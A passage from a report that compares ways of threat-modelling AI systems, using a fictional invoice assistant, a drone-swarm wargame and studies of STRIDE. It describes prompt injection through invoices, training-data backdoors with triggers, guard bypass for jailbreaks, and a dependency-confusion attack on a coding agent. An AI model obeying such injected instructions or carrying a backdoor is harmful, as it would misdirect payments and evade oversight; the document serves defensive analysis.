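The list is hard to use, though. Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday* points out that some entries overlap, such as the confidentiality of data and its storage, and that others recur under several components. Each control applies to a single risk or component, and none applies to the system as a whole. Shostack concludes that the work is more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one. The review also quotes the work's description of an attack as a coordinated exploit of several risks,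 but a list of risks doesn't show which ones an attacker could combine. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, where McGraw and colleagues did this work, says it adapted the list to large language models in January 2024.

### Eight kinds of asset and nine capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort everything an attacker might want to read or change in an AI model into eight types of asset.

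| Asset type | What it covers | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model reads, including descriptions and results of tools | The company's instructions, the invoice, retrieved documents |
| Outputs | Answers, error messages and requests to tools | Summaries, changes to records, queued payments |
| Output details | Confidence scores and explanations | The earlier invoices that the agent cites |
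| Datasets | Data for training, testing or retrieval | The vendor's training data, the document store |
| Model parameters | The numbers that training produced, and the values the model computes from them as it runs | The vendor's model |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules for judging the model | The accuracy that the company demands |
| Validation or monitoring results | What the tests and monitoring found | A record of invoices that the agent misread |
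| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, data and training | The vendor's training settings |

The analyst records what an attacker could do to each asset. Security teams usually distinguish attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each, which makes nine with availability.

| Capability | Meaning | Example |
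|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An intruder copies the document store |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | A supplier sees one of a competitor's invoices |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its effects | A fraudster learns from refused invoices which prices look suspicious |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | An outsider counts the agent's calls to the vendor |
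| Make arbitrary changes | Change any of it | An intruder rewrites the supplier database |
| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it within constraints | An intruder alters a few stored invoices subtly enough to escape notice |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly | Poisoned training data alter the model's answers |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | A supplier gets an invoice into the document store |
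| Withhold | Stop others from using it | Someone deletes the document store |

"Contribute" is the most useful addition. The invoice company's suppliers have no permission to read or write to its document store, but each can add a document by sending an invoice that the approver accepts. A check of the store's permissions would not show this. Prompt injection and some kinds of poisoning require only this ability to add content.

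An attacker usually has weaker capabilities over the whole than over the part they control. Suppose an attacker controls one of the two sources of a training dataset. People look at the data while labelling it, so the attacker can make only changes to that source that the labellers won't notice. The attacker has no access to the other source, and so can only contribute to the combined dataset. Similarly, an attacker who can rewrite a tool's description can contribute to the prompt that includes it, without seeing what the user typed.

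They also weaken as they pass from one asset to another that depends on it, such as from training data to a model. Likewise, someone who can change a model's input at will can only influence its output. If that output becomes another model's input, the influence passes to the second model.

Attackers can sometimes reverse this weakening. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an attacker measures how long a model takes to answer, which gives only indirect information about its design. The attacker may then be able to work out the design by matching the timings to those of known designs. The analyst therefore has to record each weak capability and consider what an attacker could do with it.

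### From capabilities to attacks

The method compares a record of the product with a record of known attacks. To record the product, the analyst goes through each stage of the AI's life, from collecting data to running the finished model. At each stage, the analyst lists the assets present, the vulnerabilities that affect them, and the capability each vulnerability would give an attacker. The stage matters because software that only reads a dataset, as training software usually does, cannot change the stored copy. The analyst also adds assumptions about what attackers may already have done to anything the company has bought.

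The other record lists the weakest capabilities that each known attack requires. Software can then check each attack against the product's record. An attack is in scope if every capability it requires is either in that record or implied by a stronger one there. The software returns either the vulnerabilities that make the attack possible or the requirement that rules it out. The analyst uses the results to choose defences.

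Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger. Their imaginary target is a filter that blocks racist or extremist advertisements. The attacker adds a faint pattern to training images labelled as harmless, so the filter learns to accept anything with that pattern. The attacker then puts the pattern on an extremist advertisement.

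There are several ways to get the pattern into the training data. The attacker could alter a public dataset, tamper with the victim's stored images, or compromise the software that modifies images just before training. In that last case the changes need not be subtle, because saving a new copy of the dataset for each pass through it would cost too much, so nobody reviews the modified images. Or the attacker could simply submit new images to the process that collects them. This takes the least access, so the record of attacks lists only two requirements:

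- Training dataset: contribute.
- Inputs to the finished model: make limited changes.

Both are necessary. An attacker who has poisoned the filter but can't afford advertising space has achieved nothing.

This shared vocabulary lets specialists work together. A hardware engineer may know that a fault lets an attacker briefly change a model's parameters, but not which attacks on AI this makes possible. The engineer can record the capability, and the comparison will show which attacks it enables. The defence can also be placed somewhere other than the original weakness. For example, a company that suspects a backdoor in a self-driving car's vision model could check the model's output against a laser sensor's readings, which may be cheaper than retraining the model.

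The comparison can exaggerate the danger because it checks each requirement separately. An employee of the data supplier might be able to contribute to the training data, while only an advertiser can submit images. If an attack requires both, neither can carry it out alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell analysts to distinguish between attackers with different access, but their published algorithm puts all the capabilities in a single set, so the analyst has to keep track of who has each one.

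### A document search system and a programming agent

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG, a system in which a language model answers questions using a company's documents. They look for weaknesses in the gateway that receives requests, the database that stores the documents in searchable form, and the guard software that filters the model's input and output. They write that a jailbreak would require an attacker to craft a query, get past the guard and receive the unfiltered answer. They judge that clever wording might get past the guard, so they recommend concentrating on that weakness instead of adding defences everywhere.

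The advice is sensible, but the case is weak evidence for the method. One requirement for the jailbreak is the ability to bypass the guard, so the analyst has to judge the guard's strength to complete the comparison. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not report attacking the system to check their judgement.

Their other case is an agent that writes, builds and debugs Rust programs. Suppose a company keeps some of its packages in a private registry. An attacker publishes a malicious package in the public registry under the name of one of these packages, then gets the agent to use that name without specifying the private registry. When the agent builds the program, the build software downloads the attacker's package, whose code runs with the same privileges as the rest of the project. Someone who examined the build software alone would see it download the package the project named.

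This example shows that component-first analysis can describe a path through several parts. But several assets the path depends on, including the project's code, the environment where commands run, and the login details for the private registry, are not among the eight standard types. Those types suit models better than they suit the tools that agents use. In both cases, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also describe some capabilities as "read", "write" and "execute" instead of using their own nine. Analysts can add categories, but a record of attacks is reusable only if everyone describes assets and capabilities in the same way.

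In the Rust case, the analyst also starts from a named attack, dependency confusion, and works out what it would require. The analyst would still need another way to find an attack that nobody had named.

### The case against working from a catalogue

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues developed the method partly because they saw problems with attack-first frameworks such as MITRE's ATLAS. They argue that an analyst who starts from attacks cannot reuse the work, cannot keep up with new attacks, and needs to see inside suppliers' systems.

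MITRE ATLAS more than doubled in size between October 2021 and September 2025, from 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates every month.

Suppose a company has ten AI products and wants to check each against 100 attacks. An attack-first analyst would do 1,000 analyses. With the asset-centric method, people would describe the 100 attacks and ten products once each, and software would make the 1,000 comparisons. A new attack would require one new description instead of ten analyses. This would save work if the descriptions are good enough that nobody has to check the results by hand.

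Most of this saving comes from describing attacks and products in the same terms, which an attack-first analyst could also do. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that MITRE could add asset requirements to ATLAS itself. MITRE has also made it easier to choose where to start by giving each technique a maturity rating, which records whether there is evidence of its use beyond research settings. Analysts can filter the catalogue by this rating, but those who skip immature techniques risk overlooking one that criminals adopt soon afterwards.

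The three complaints apply differently to an analyst who starts from the losses of the whole system:

| Complaint | Attack-first analysis | Starting from losses |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst cannot reuse the work | Applies, unless the analyst records the product in reusable terms | Applies between products, but much less to new attacks on the same product |
| The work grows with every new attack | Applies | Applies only where the new attack reopens a path |
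| The analyst needs to see inside suppliers' systems | Applies | Applies |

For example, a new way to hide instructions in a PDF would not change the invoice company's losses, its control structure or its rule about unconfirmed accounts. The top-down analyst would have to reconsider only the places where the company relied on detecting hidden text. But if the company then built an assistant for staff expenses, the analyst would need a new control structure, because different people would give different commands. A component-first analyst could reuse the entry for the vendor's model if both assistants used it.

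The asset-centric method gives the analyst a way to record assumptions about the vendor's systems, but it doesn't let the analyst see inside them either.

### Assumptions about bought-in models and data

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have the analyst write down which capabilities an attacker might already have gained over a model, and justify any limits on them. Limits are needed because a company that assumed attackers had complete control over a model before delivery could never use it. The justification can come from provenance (a record of where the model came from and what happened to it), from the producer's reputation, or from facts about the model, such as wide use and study by independent researchers.

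The invoice company might record that an attacker can contribute to the vendor's training data, because the vendor uses text from the public web. It might also record that an attacker cannot change the model's parameters directly, because the vendor is a large company that controls access to them. Both entries describe how the vendor made the model, so the company can reuse them for other products, but it has to check that the reasons still hold, especially when the vendor releases a new version.

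Many companies would have trouble justifying such entries. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report on a workshop in the UK, 78% of participants said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, so the exact figure means little. The report also explains why a supplier's reputation is weak evidence. In 2020, attackers put malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations used. More people may have examined a widely used product, but it is also a better target for attackers.

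Even so, making a weak assumption is better than leaving out what the analyst can't see. In a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) applied a list of threats to Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download. Karagjaur found documentation for adjusting the model but not for its original training, so treated threats to the training system as inapplicable. But Mistral must have trained the model somehow, and an attacker could have poisoned the training data whether or not the documentation was public. An analyst using the Intel method would record an assumption about that training, which someone could later challenge.

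An analyst who traced a wrongful payment back to the vendor's model could write the same record as one who started from the components. They might use it differently, though. The analyst who started from the components would use it to ask which known attacks are possible, and the other would use it to ask whether a wrongful payment could result.

### The invoice assistant from the bottom up

A component-first analyst can follow the fraudulent email through the invoice assistant as follows.

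| Asset | What the fraudster can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The attached invoice | Make arbitrary changes | The fraudster writes it |
| The agent's whole input | Contribute | The invoice joins the company's instructions and the retrieved documents |
| The agent's output | Influence | The output depends on the input |
| The supplier database | Influence | The agent's output can include a change to a record |
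| The payment | Influence | The payment tool looks up the account in the database |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues intend their method to extend an ordinary threat model, which would include the supplier database even though it is not an AI asset. The analyst therefore finds the whole path from email to payment without starting from the loss. The analyst also finds the path through the document store, because an approved invoice contributes to a dataset that supplies part of the agent's later inputs.

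Working through the asset types also brings in test results, which were in neither the control structure nor the attack tree. If the company keeps a record of the invoices the agent misread in testing, a fraudster who obtained it would learn which tricks work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list validation results as an asset for this reason. The company should protect the record as carefully as the supplier database, but the testers who keep it may not realise how valuable it is.

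However, the table uses "influence" for both a poisoned dataset that makes the agent slightly more trusting and an injected instruction that specifies every digit of a bank account number. For this fraud, the second is equivalent to permission to edit the account. If the record of attacks listed limited changes to the supplier database as a requirement for payment fraud, the software would compare that requirement with "influence" and wrongly report that the attack was out of scope.

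The backdoor example has the same problem. Suppose someone has poisoned the vendor's training data so that the agent trusts any invoice containing a certain phrase. A fraudster then only needs to add the phrase to an invoice. But the published requirements for a backdoor are to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the input. The fraudster can only contribute to the input, which is a weaker capability, so a literal comparison would rule out the attack. The requirement to change the input suits an image filter, where the attacker has to alter a picture, but not a language model that reads several documents together. An experienced analyst would notice this and write a separate entry. Reuse therefore saves less work, because someone has to check whether each description fits each kind of model.

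### Where the approver fits

The eight asset types do not include people. In the Intel paper, people appear as attackers, as users who need protection, and as staff who label data or check the work. Human approval is also one of the proposed defences for the Rust agent, but the paper does not examine whether an attacker who controlled the agent could mislead the person approving its changes.

An analyst could still add the approver. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe how a model's output becomes the input to guard software. The approver would similarly take the agent's summary as input, so a fraudster who can influence the summary could also influence the approval. The method can therefore represent this path, but an analyst working only from the standard types would have no particular reason to look for it.

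The approver's reliance on the summary is harder to capture. Suppose the company changed the approval screen to show the original invoice and any recent change to the supplier's bank details. The fraudster could still influence the approval through the summary, so the label in the analysis would stay the same, but the approver would have a good chance of noticing the new account. To see the improvement, the analyst has to ask what else the approver can check and how much of it the attacker also controls. In the invented figures for the attack tree, the approver missed either 10% or 80% of bad payments, depending on the answers.

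Including people in the diagram doesn't solve this. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, present ThreatFinderAI, a tool whose diagrams can include people as "actors". They used it to advise a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. Because a legal adviser would check each letter, the researchers treated accuracy as less critical and made the confidentiality of customer data the main goal. The tool then displayed only four of the ten assets it had found.

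The same reasoning would be a mistake for the invoice company. Its approver checks every payment by reading the agent's summary, so the check does not make errors in that summary matter less. The legal adviser is in a better position because they read the letter itself, which is what matters. Von der Assen and colleagues did allow for some failures of review, and included the cost of a dispute if nobody noticed copyrighted material in a letter.

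### Do these methods help people find threats?

von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on the design of a healthcare data platform. The user draws the system from a set of 72 symbols for AI assets, and the tool looks up threats to each asset in ATLAS and two other catalogues. Four experts had already analysed the platform without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven people with no background in security then used the tool on the same design. According to the experts, four of the seven found all the relevant threats. Those four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist.

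That result is encouraging for beginners, but it partly reflects the tool's catalogue of 96 threats, which includes all 44 that the experts found. The participants could therefore succeed by selecting from a list. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they do not report how many irrelevant ones the participants kept. No group used a different method, so the experiment can't show whether starting from assets helped.

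Karagjaur evaluated the Tartu threat model differently, by comparing it with Mistral Small. The threat model covers 24 attack variants on seven parts of a language-model system, which Karagjaur drew from a review of 45 sources. Karagjaur gave one point for each of the six parts that Mistral Small clearly had and half a point for the seventh, the training system. The total of 6.5 out of 7 gave a completeness score of 0.93.

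This score measures the share of listed parts that exist in the real system, so it doesn't penalise a threat model for omitting parts such as the invoice company's approver. A threat model that listed only "the model" would score a perfect 1.0. Karagjaur also did the scoring alone and names this as a possible source of bias.

Karagjaur then tried published jailbreak prompts on the model. Of the 100 prompts, 73 were usable because they did not depend on an image. Without a safety measure, 57 of the 73 (78%) produced harmful output, and 51 (70%) still did with Mistral's optional safety instruction. The difference is only six prompts, and Karagjaur ran each prompt once in each condition, so some of it may be chance.

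The experiment confirms that one threat on the list is real, but not that the list helped anyone find it, since Karagjaur chose the jailbreak from already published attacks. The invoice company could not use the 78% as an estimate of its own risk, because the prompts tried to make a model produce harmful text, whereas a fraudster wants the agent to make an ordinary-looking change to a bank account.

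## Does starting from the whole system find attacks that other methods miss?

There is some evidence that starting from the whole system finds attacks that other methods miss, but little of it comes from systems that contain AI. The main exception is a wargame that Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute presented in March 2026. Both sides used forms of STPA-Sec, so the game shows what kinds of attack the method can find, but not whether a team that started from the components would have missed them.

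### A drone swarm under attack

In the game, a swarm of drones guards the perimeter of a military base. One operator supervises the whole swarm by telling an AI agent what the drones should achieve. The agent issues mission commands, and it reports alerts to the operator. A vision model searches the sensor data for people and objects, and flight control software steers each drone.

The defenders, or Blue team, took this design through the four steps of STPA-Sec. The attackers, or Red team, had incomplete knowledge of it. They chose the losses they wanted to cause and worked out what any system for the job would have to do, using a method that Walsh and colleagues credit to Poh. This gave them five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and aircraft, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable and on its route, and recognising and remembering what to report.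 Blue's system had all five. Red then looked for unsafe commands and for attacks that could cause them. It prioritised attacks that should work however Blue had built the system, and noted what it would need to find out before trying them.

Both teams listed the same four losses but numbered them differently.

| Loss | Blue's number | Red's number |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of equipment or property | 2 | 4 |
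| Failure to defend the base | 3 | 2 |
| Loss of sensitive information | 4 | 1 |

If the numbers reflect priorities, Blue would have dealt last with the loss that Red most wanted to cause.

The hazards also matched closely, which Walsh and colleagues expected because hazards don't depend on how the system is built. Blue's list covered collisions, false alarms, undetected intruders, leaks and capture, but surprisingly missed one of Red's six hazards, that a drone becomes uncontrollable. An uncontrollable drone might well hit something, so Blue's list covered some of the consequences. But an analyst who works down from a list of hazards has less reason to look for the causes of a hazard that isn't on it.

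Red proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

Walsh and colleagues leave open whether Red or Blue won. They conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, although Blue used it and failed to anticipate 11 attacks, more than half of the total. They don't say how many of those 11 worked. Only ten attacks had any success, so at least one of the 11 must have failed, but all ten could have been attacks that Blue didn't anticipate.

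Both teams used much the same method, so the surprises probably came from something else, such as what the team members knew or how an attacker looks at a system. This result supports having a separate team repeat the analysis more than it supports any particular method.

### Three ways to avoid an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

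In one attack, the intruders disguise themselves as the base's own forces. Red reasoned that any system guarding a base must not raise alerts about friendly soldiers. Blue identified its own forces by AprilTags, printed patterns that a camera can recognise, so the attack failed. That conclusion seems to assume that the intruders can't steal or copy a tag.

In another, the intruders wear adversarial patches, patterns designed to make a vision model overlook the wearer. Blue had considered training the model to resist such patches and processing images to weaken the patches' effect. The teams could not determine on paper whether these defences would work, and Walsh and colleagues note that the attack needs practical red teaming.

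The attack that succeeded was a diversion. A drone automatically leaves its planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers create something ambiguous in one place and enter at another. Blue had no defence against this. The vision model correctly reports an unclear object and the drone correctly takes a closer look, so testing either part alone might reveal nothing wrong. A fraudster could try a similar diversion on the invoice company by sending twenty odd-looking invoices on the same day as the fraudulent one, leaving the approver little time to check it.

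The published list names 20 of the 21 attacks. Judging by their titles, five target the AI models:

- adversarial patches that prevent an alert
- a prompt injection placed in the physical environment
- false detections that poison the language model's memory
- images that cause false alerts
- a way to defeat detection that relies on majority classification

Three others exploit how the system responds to what it sees: the disguise, the diversion, and a version of the diversion that draws away two drones at once. The remaining 12 target other parts of the system or its surroundings. They include jamming the radio, draining the battery, stringing wires less than a millimetre thick across a drone's path, and overwhelming the operator with alerts.

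Only a quarter of the named attacks targeted the models. This fits Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that STPA-Sec steers red teams towards the whole system and the connections between its parts. But a competent red team might have thought of attacking a drone's radio, battery and satellite navigation without any special method. No team started from the components, so we can't tell from the game how much STPA-Sec contributed.

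The scores also rest partly on judgement. The successes, partial successes and failures add up to 21, so no result was counted as unknown. Walsh and colleagues must therefore have put the patch attack into one of those groups, even though it still needed a practical test. With only three complete successes, changing one verdict would make a noticeable difference.

### The complaint that red teams attack only the model

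Steering a red team towards the whole system is valuable only if red teams would otherwise neglect it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do, based on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about red teaming in ordinary cyber security. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers also left out several stages that cyber red teams report, including planning the exercise with the system's owner, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities and exploiting its ordinary software.

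The choice of papers probably explains part of this result, since a paper is likely to count as AI red teaming because it attacks an AI. The missing stages are more informative, because a team that attacks a model can still begin by asking what an attacker would want from the system around it. However, the review covers published research, which may differ from what companies' own red teams do.

Sinha and colleagues also say that AI red teams pay too little attention to real-world harm. Critics of jailbreak research complain that researchers pursue small gains in the success rate without considering what an attacker could do with the result. For example, researchers may get a model to produce forbidden text without checking whether a web search would have found the same thing. Real attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in ordinary software.

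Testing the model alone can make a system seem more or less secure than it is. Sinha and colleagues point out that secure components can form an insecure system, and that designers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. Even if a red team found that the invoice company's agent obeys 30% of injected instructions, those instructions would still have to get past the finance team's phone check before causing a payment.

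*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a similar complaint, but bases it on history, earlier research and systems theory instead of new data. It traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. According to the paper, red teaming was meant to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas many AI companies test something they have already built.

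Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine every stage of a system's life, from first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, and stakeholders would state what they cannot allow the system to do. That is close to the first step of STPA-Sec. During design, the team would ask how components might interact unexpectedly and whether users might rely on the system too much. The invoice company could have asked both questions about its approver before it built anything.

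These sources are not entirely independent. Sinha and several co-authors work at the institute that ran the wargame, and Walsh and colleagues cite Sinha's research as part of the reason for running it. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations, offers separate support. Its review of earlier research also concludes that work on red-teaming methods has focused mainly on the generative models.

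Some red teams already take a broader view. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe Microsoft's red teaming of more than 100 generative AI products. Their first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people use it. Another is that attackers don't have to compute gradients, which show how to adjust an input to change a model's answer. Majumdar and colleagues cite this work when they say that many current approaches neglect how weaknesses appear in production systems. That criticism may be fair of much of the field but not of Microsoft.

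### What only a test of the model can measure

Sinha and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that AI and ordinary software differ in kind and that each needs red teams focused on its own problems. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They worry that cyber security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly.

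Sinha and colleagues reject the separation because attackers move freely between the two, but they accept that AI needs its own tests. People often fail to predict where a model will succeed or fail, and the cause of a failure may be hard to find even afterwards. In ordinary software, a reviewer can often trace a vulnerability to a particular mistake, such as failing to check a program's input.

The wargame's patch attack shows why such tests are needed. The control structure shows that a missed detection would be dangerous, but a tester has to try patches on the vision model to learn how often they would make it miss someone. Similarly, an analyst can work out that leaked training data would harm the vendor's customers, but only a test of the model can measure how much of that data an attacker could extract.

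Rare failures are another reason to test the model separately. Suppose an injected instruction works 2% of the time. A team that sends 20 malicious invoices through the complete assistant has a 67% chance of seeing no failures (0.98²⁰). If the team sends 1,000 such instructions directly to the model, it should see about 20 failures. The rate may be different in the complete assistant, but the team can try the successful attacks there.

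Other parts of the system can also hide a weakness in the model. If an output filter catches everything the model leaks during a test, the complete system will pass, and the testers may not realise that only the filter is stopping the leaks. They might then approve a small change to the filter that exposes the weakness.

A weakness in one model may also exist in others. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented. A report on how the model failed would have been more useful to Google than a report that one company's assistant had paid the wrong supplier.

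Some of these weaknesses last a long time. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can fool a classifier, but according to Sinha and colleagues they have made little progress in preventing it. Programmers, by contrast, can often correct an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code. A company that uses a model with such a lasting weakness needs to know about it early enough to design around it.

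A red team's tools limit what it can find, whichever level it works at. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team testing a bank, where lockpicks may be essential for testing the building but could make employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to deceive them. Similarly, software that sends thousands of prompts to a model won't reveal that the invoice company's approver never sees the original invoice. By contrast, the Red team in the wargame could propose the patch attack, but the exercise couldn't establish whether the patch would work.

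### Experiments on conventional software

Researchers have also compared threat-modelling methods on conventional software. Some of the experiments described here compared a narrower view of a system with a wider one, but none tested STPA-Sec.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested two forms of STRIDE in a controlled experiment. They had 110 master's students, working in 27 teams, analyse the design of a home monitoring system. Some teams used STRIDE-per-element and the others used the slightly wider STRIDE-per-interaction. The researchers checked each team's results against a list of the threats in that team's diagram.

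Teams that used the narrower method, which considers single elements, found 62% of the threats on average, compared with 49% for teams that considered interactions, a statistically significant difference. They also found more correct threats per hour (4.35 against 3.27), but that difference could be due to chance. About 60% of the threats that each group reported were correct. The interaction method has more complicated reference tables, and these, rather than its wider view, may have held its teams back.

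*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 master's students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. The interaction teams did slightly better this time. They found 3.57 correct threats per hour, compared with 2.5 for the other teams, and 43% of the threats they reported were correct, compared with 40%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results were too uncertain to show that the methods perform equally well. One pair in the interaction group found ten threats in about 55 minutes, and without that pair the group's average falls to about 2.8 per hour. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure the share of all threats that each team found, so they could not check the one significant overall difference in the original experiment.

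In both experiments, a threat counted as correct only if the team assigned it to the right place in the diagram and the right STRIDE category. This makes scoring more consistent, but it gives a team little credit for seeing how several threats combine. A team that traced a false notice of new bank details through to a payment might score no better than one that found only the false notice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a wider view helps people find long attack paths.

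*Finding Security Threats That Matter*, an industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, comes closer to answering that question. It compared STRIDE-per-element with eSTRIDE at two automotive companies. In eSTRIDE, a team first decides which assets matter most and what could harm them. It then follows each important asset along its whole path through the system and skips types of threat that don't affect the main concern. For a truck's software update, for instance, the team would follow the software from the company's storage to the truck's control unit, concentrating on whether an attacker could alter it.

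Each company had one team of three or four people for each method. The truck maker's staff had experience of threat analysis and examined such an update. The other company develops and tests self-driving technology. Its staff were new to threat analysis and examined a system for testing vehicle software.

| Result | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
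|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 (33%) | 8 (62%) | 6 (15%) | 15 (47%) |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

The eSTRIDE teams, which followed whole paths, found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the element-by-element STRIDE teams, but not more threats overall. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. At the self-driving company, however, the STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team missed.

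The researchers counted 15 of the truck maker's threats as incorrect, most of them because the team hadn't written enough for the researchers to assess them. The comparison of errors at the truck maker may therefore reflect how well the teams documented their work.

It is unclear how much of the advantage came from following whole paths. The eSTRIDE teams also ranked the assets before looking for threats, and setting out to ignore minor matters should itself raise the share of important threats a team finds. Each company had only one team per method, so a strong team could also have made its method look good. Several of the researchers had developed eSTRIDE, and the researchers assessed the threats' priorities themselves, consulting the companies in less clear cases. The advantage did appear at two companies with very different levels of experience, which makes chance differences between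 teams a less likely explanation.

Experiments with attack trees give some support to starting from a goal. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), Karpati, Redda and colleagues had practitioners try attack trees and misuse cases, which describe ways someone could abuse a system, at their workplaces. The practitioners tended to identify more threats with attack trees, as students had in two earlier experiments. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites Opdahl and Sindre as also concluding that attack trees allowed better analysis.

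But Karpati and colleagues also found that misuse cases tended to bring out threats from earlier stages of development, so they recommend using both misuse cases and attack trees. This complicates the case for attack trees, because threat modelling depends so much on starting early. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of starting from a goal, since the two methods differ in many other ways, including their diagrams.

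Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which Jung and colleagues compared a whole-system safety method with a component-based version of it. The whole-system method, fault trees, starts from a failure and breaks it down into its causes. The other, component integrated fault trees, organises the same kind of analysis around components. Seven doctoral candidates tried both methods, and 11 practitioners later repeated the experiment. Jung and colleagues found no major difference in the quality of the results, though participants perceived some differences between the methods. With so few participants, the experiment could probably have detected only a large advantage for either method.

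Results in this field can also change when researchers repeat an experiment. Mbaka and Tuma report that Labunets and colleagues first found a visual risk assessment method more effective than a written one for identifying threats. In their replication, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls identified. A single experiment that favours starting from the whole system would therefore be weak evidence until someone else repeated it.

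In the comparison described earlier, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to the same AI-enabled product, but none of the methods started from the losses of the whole system. Both teams in the wargame did start there. Neither study compared a top-down team with a component-first team, so neither can identify an attack that only the top-down team found.

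## Where does each approach fail, and how can the two be combined?

Top-down analysis takes many people's time and depends on the team's understanding of the system, which may be wrong. Component-first analysis is easier to start, but it can leave a team with hundreds of findings and no basis for deciding which to address first. A team can use each approach to correct the other.

### What goes wrong when analysts start from the whole

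The most common complaint about top-down analysis is how much work it takes. For the invoice assistant, finance, the auditors, the mail administrators and an expert on language models all have to agree on what must never happen. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) says that developers rarely use hazard analysis outside safety-critical industries, because it is slow and few of them know how to do it. In interview studies the paper cites, practitioners wanted incentives and support from managers before taking it up.

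Some of this labour comes with any careful method. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that STRIDE and similar methods also need a lot of manual work and expert knowledge. In the automotive case study, following whole paths took more time at one company and less at the other. It's harder to reduce the range of people needed. The UK Government's *Performing threat modelling* recommends that security specialists do the threat modelling with input from the delivery team. However, neither group necessarily knows what finance does when a supplier changes banks.

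A wrong diagram is a more serious problem, because every later step relies on it. For example, the control structure might show the approver checking payments one at a time, when in practice the approver clears forty together on a Friday afternoon. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which relied on public documents and so describes how work is supposed to happen. The invoice company can make its diagram more accurate by following a few real invoices from arrival to payment and by checking permissions in the software instead of asking people about them. It should also describe the system in plain words. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research in which written descriptions were sometimes more useful than data-flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete.

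Scenarios can also be too abstract to test. Carlucci and colleagues limited their control structure to three controllers because a full model of an AI developer would have been too dense to work with. One of their unsafe actions is that the oversight team stops an AI agent too late, which nobody can test without knowing how late is too late. They come closer to a testable scenario when they question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for an agent that acts quickly. The remedy is to keep refining a scenario until it specifies what the attacker sends, what each part should do and what would count as failure. For example, "the approver acts on a misleading summary" could become "the summary names supplier A, the payment goes to supplier B, and the approver approves it".

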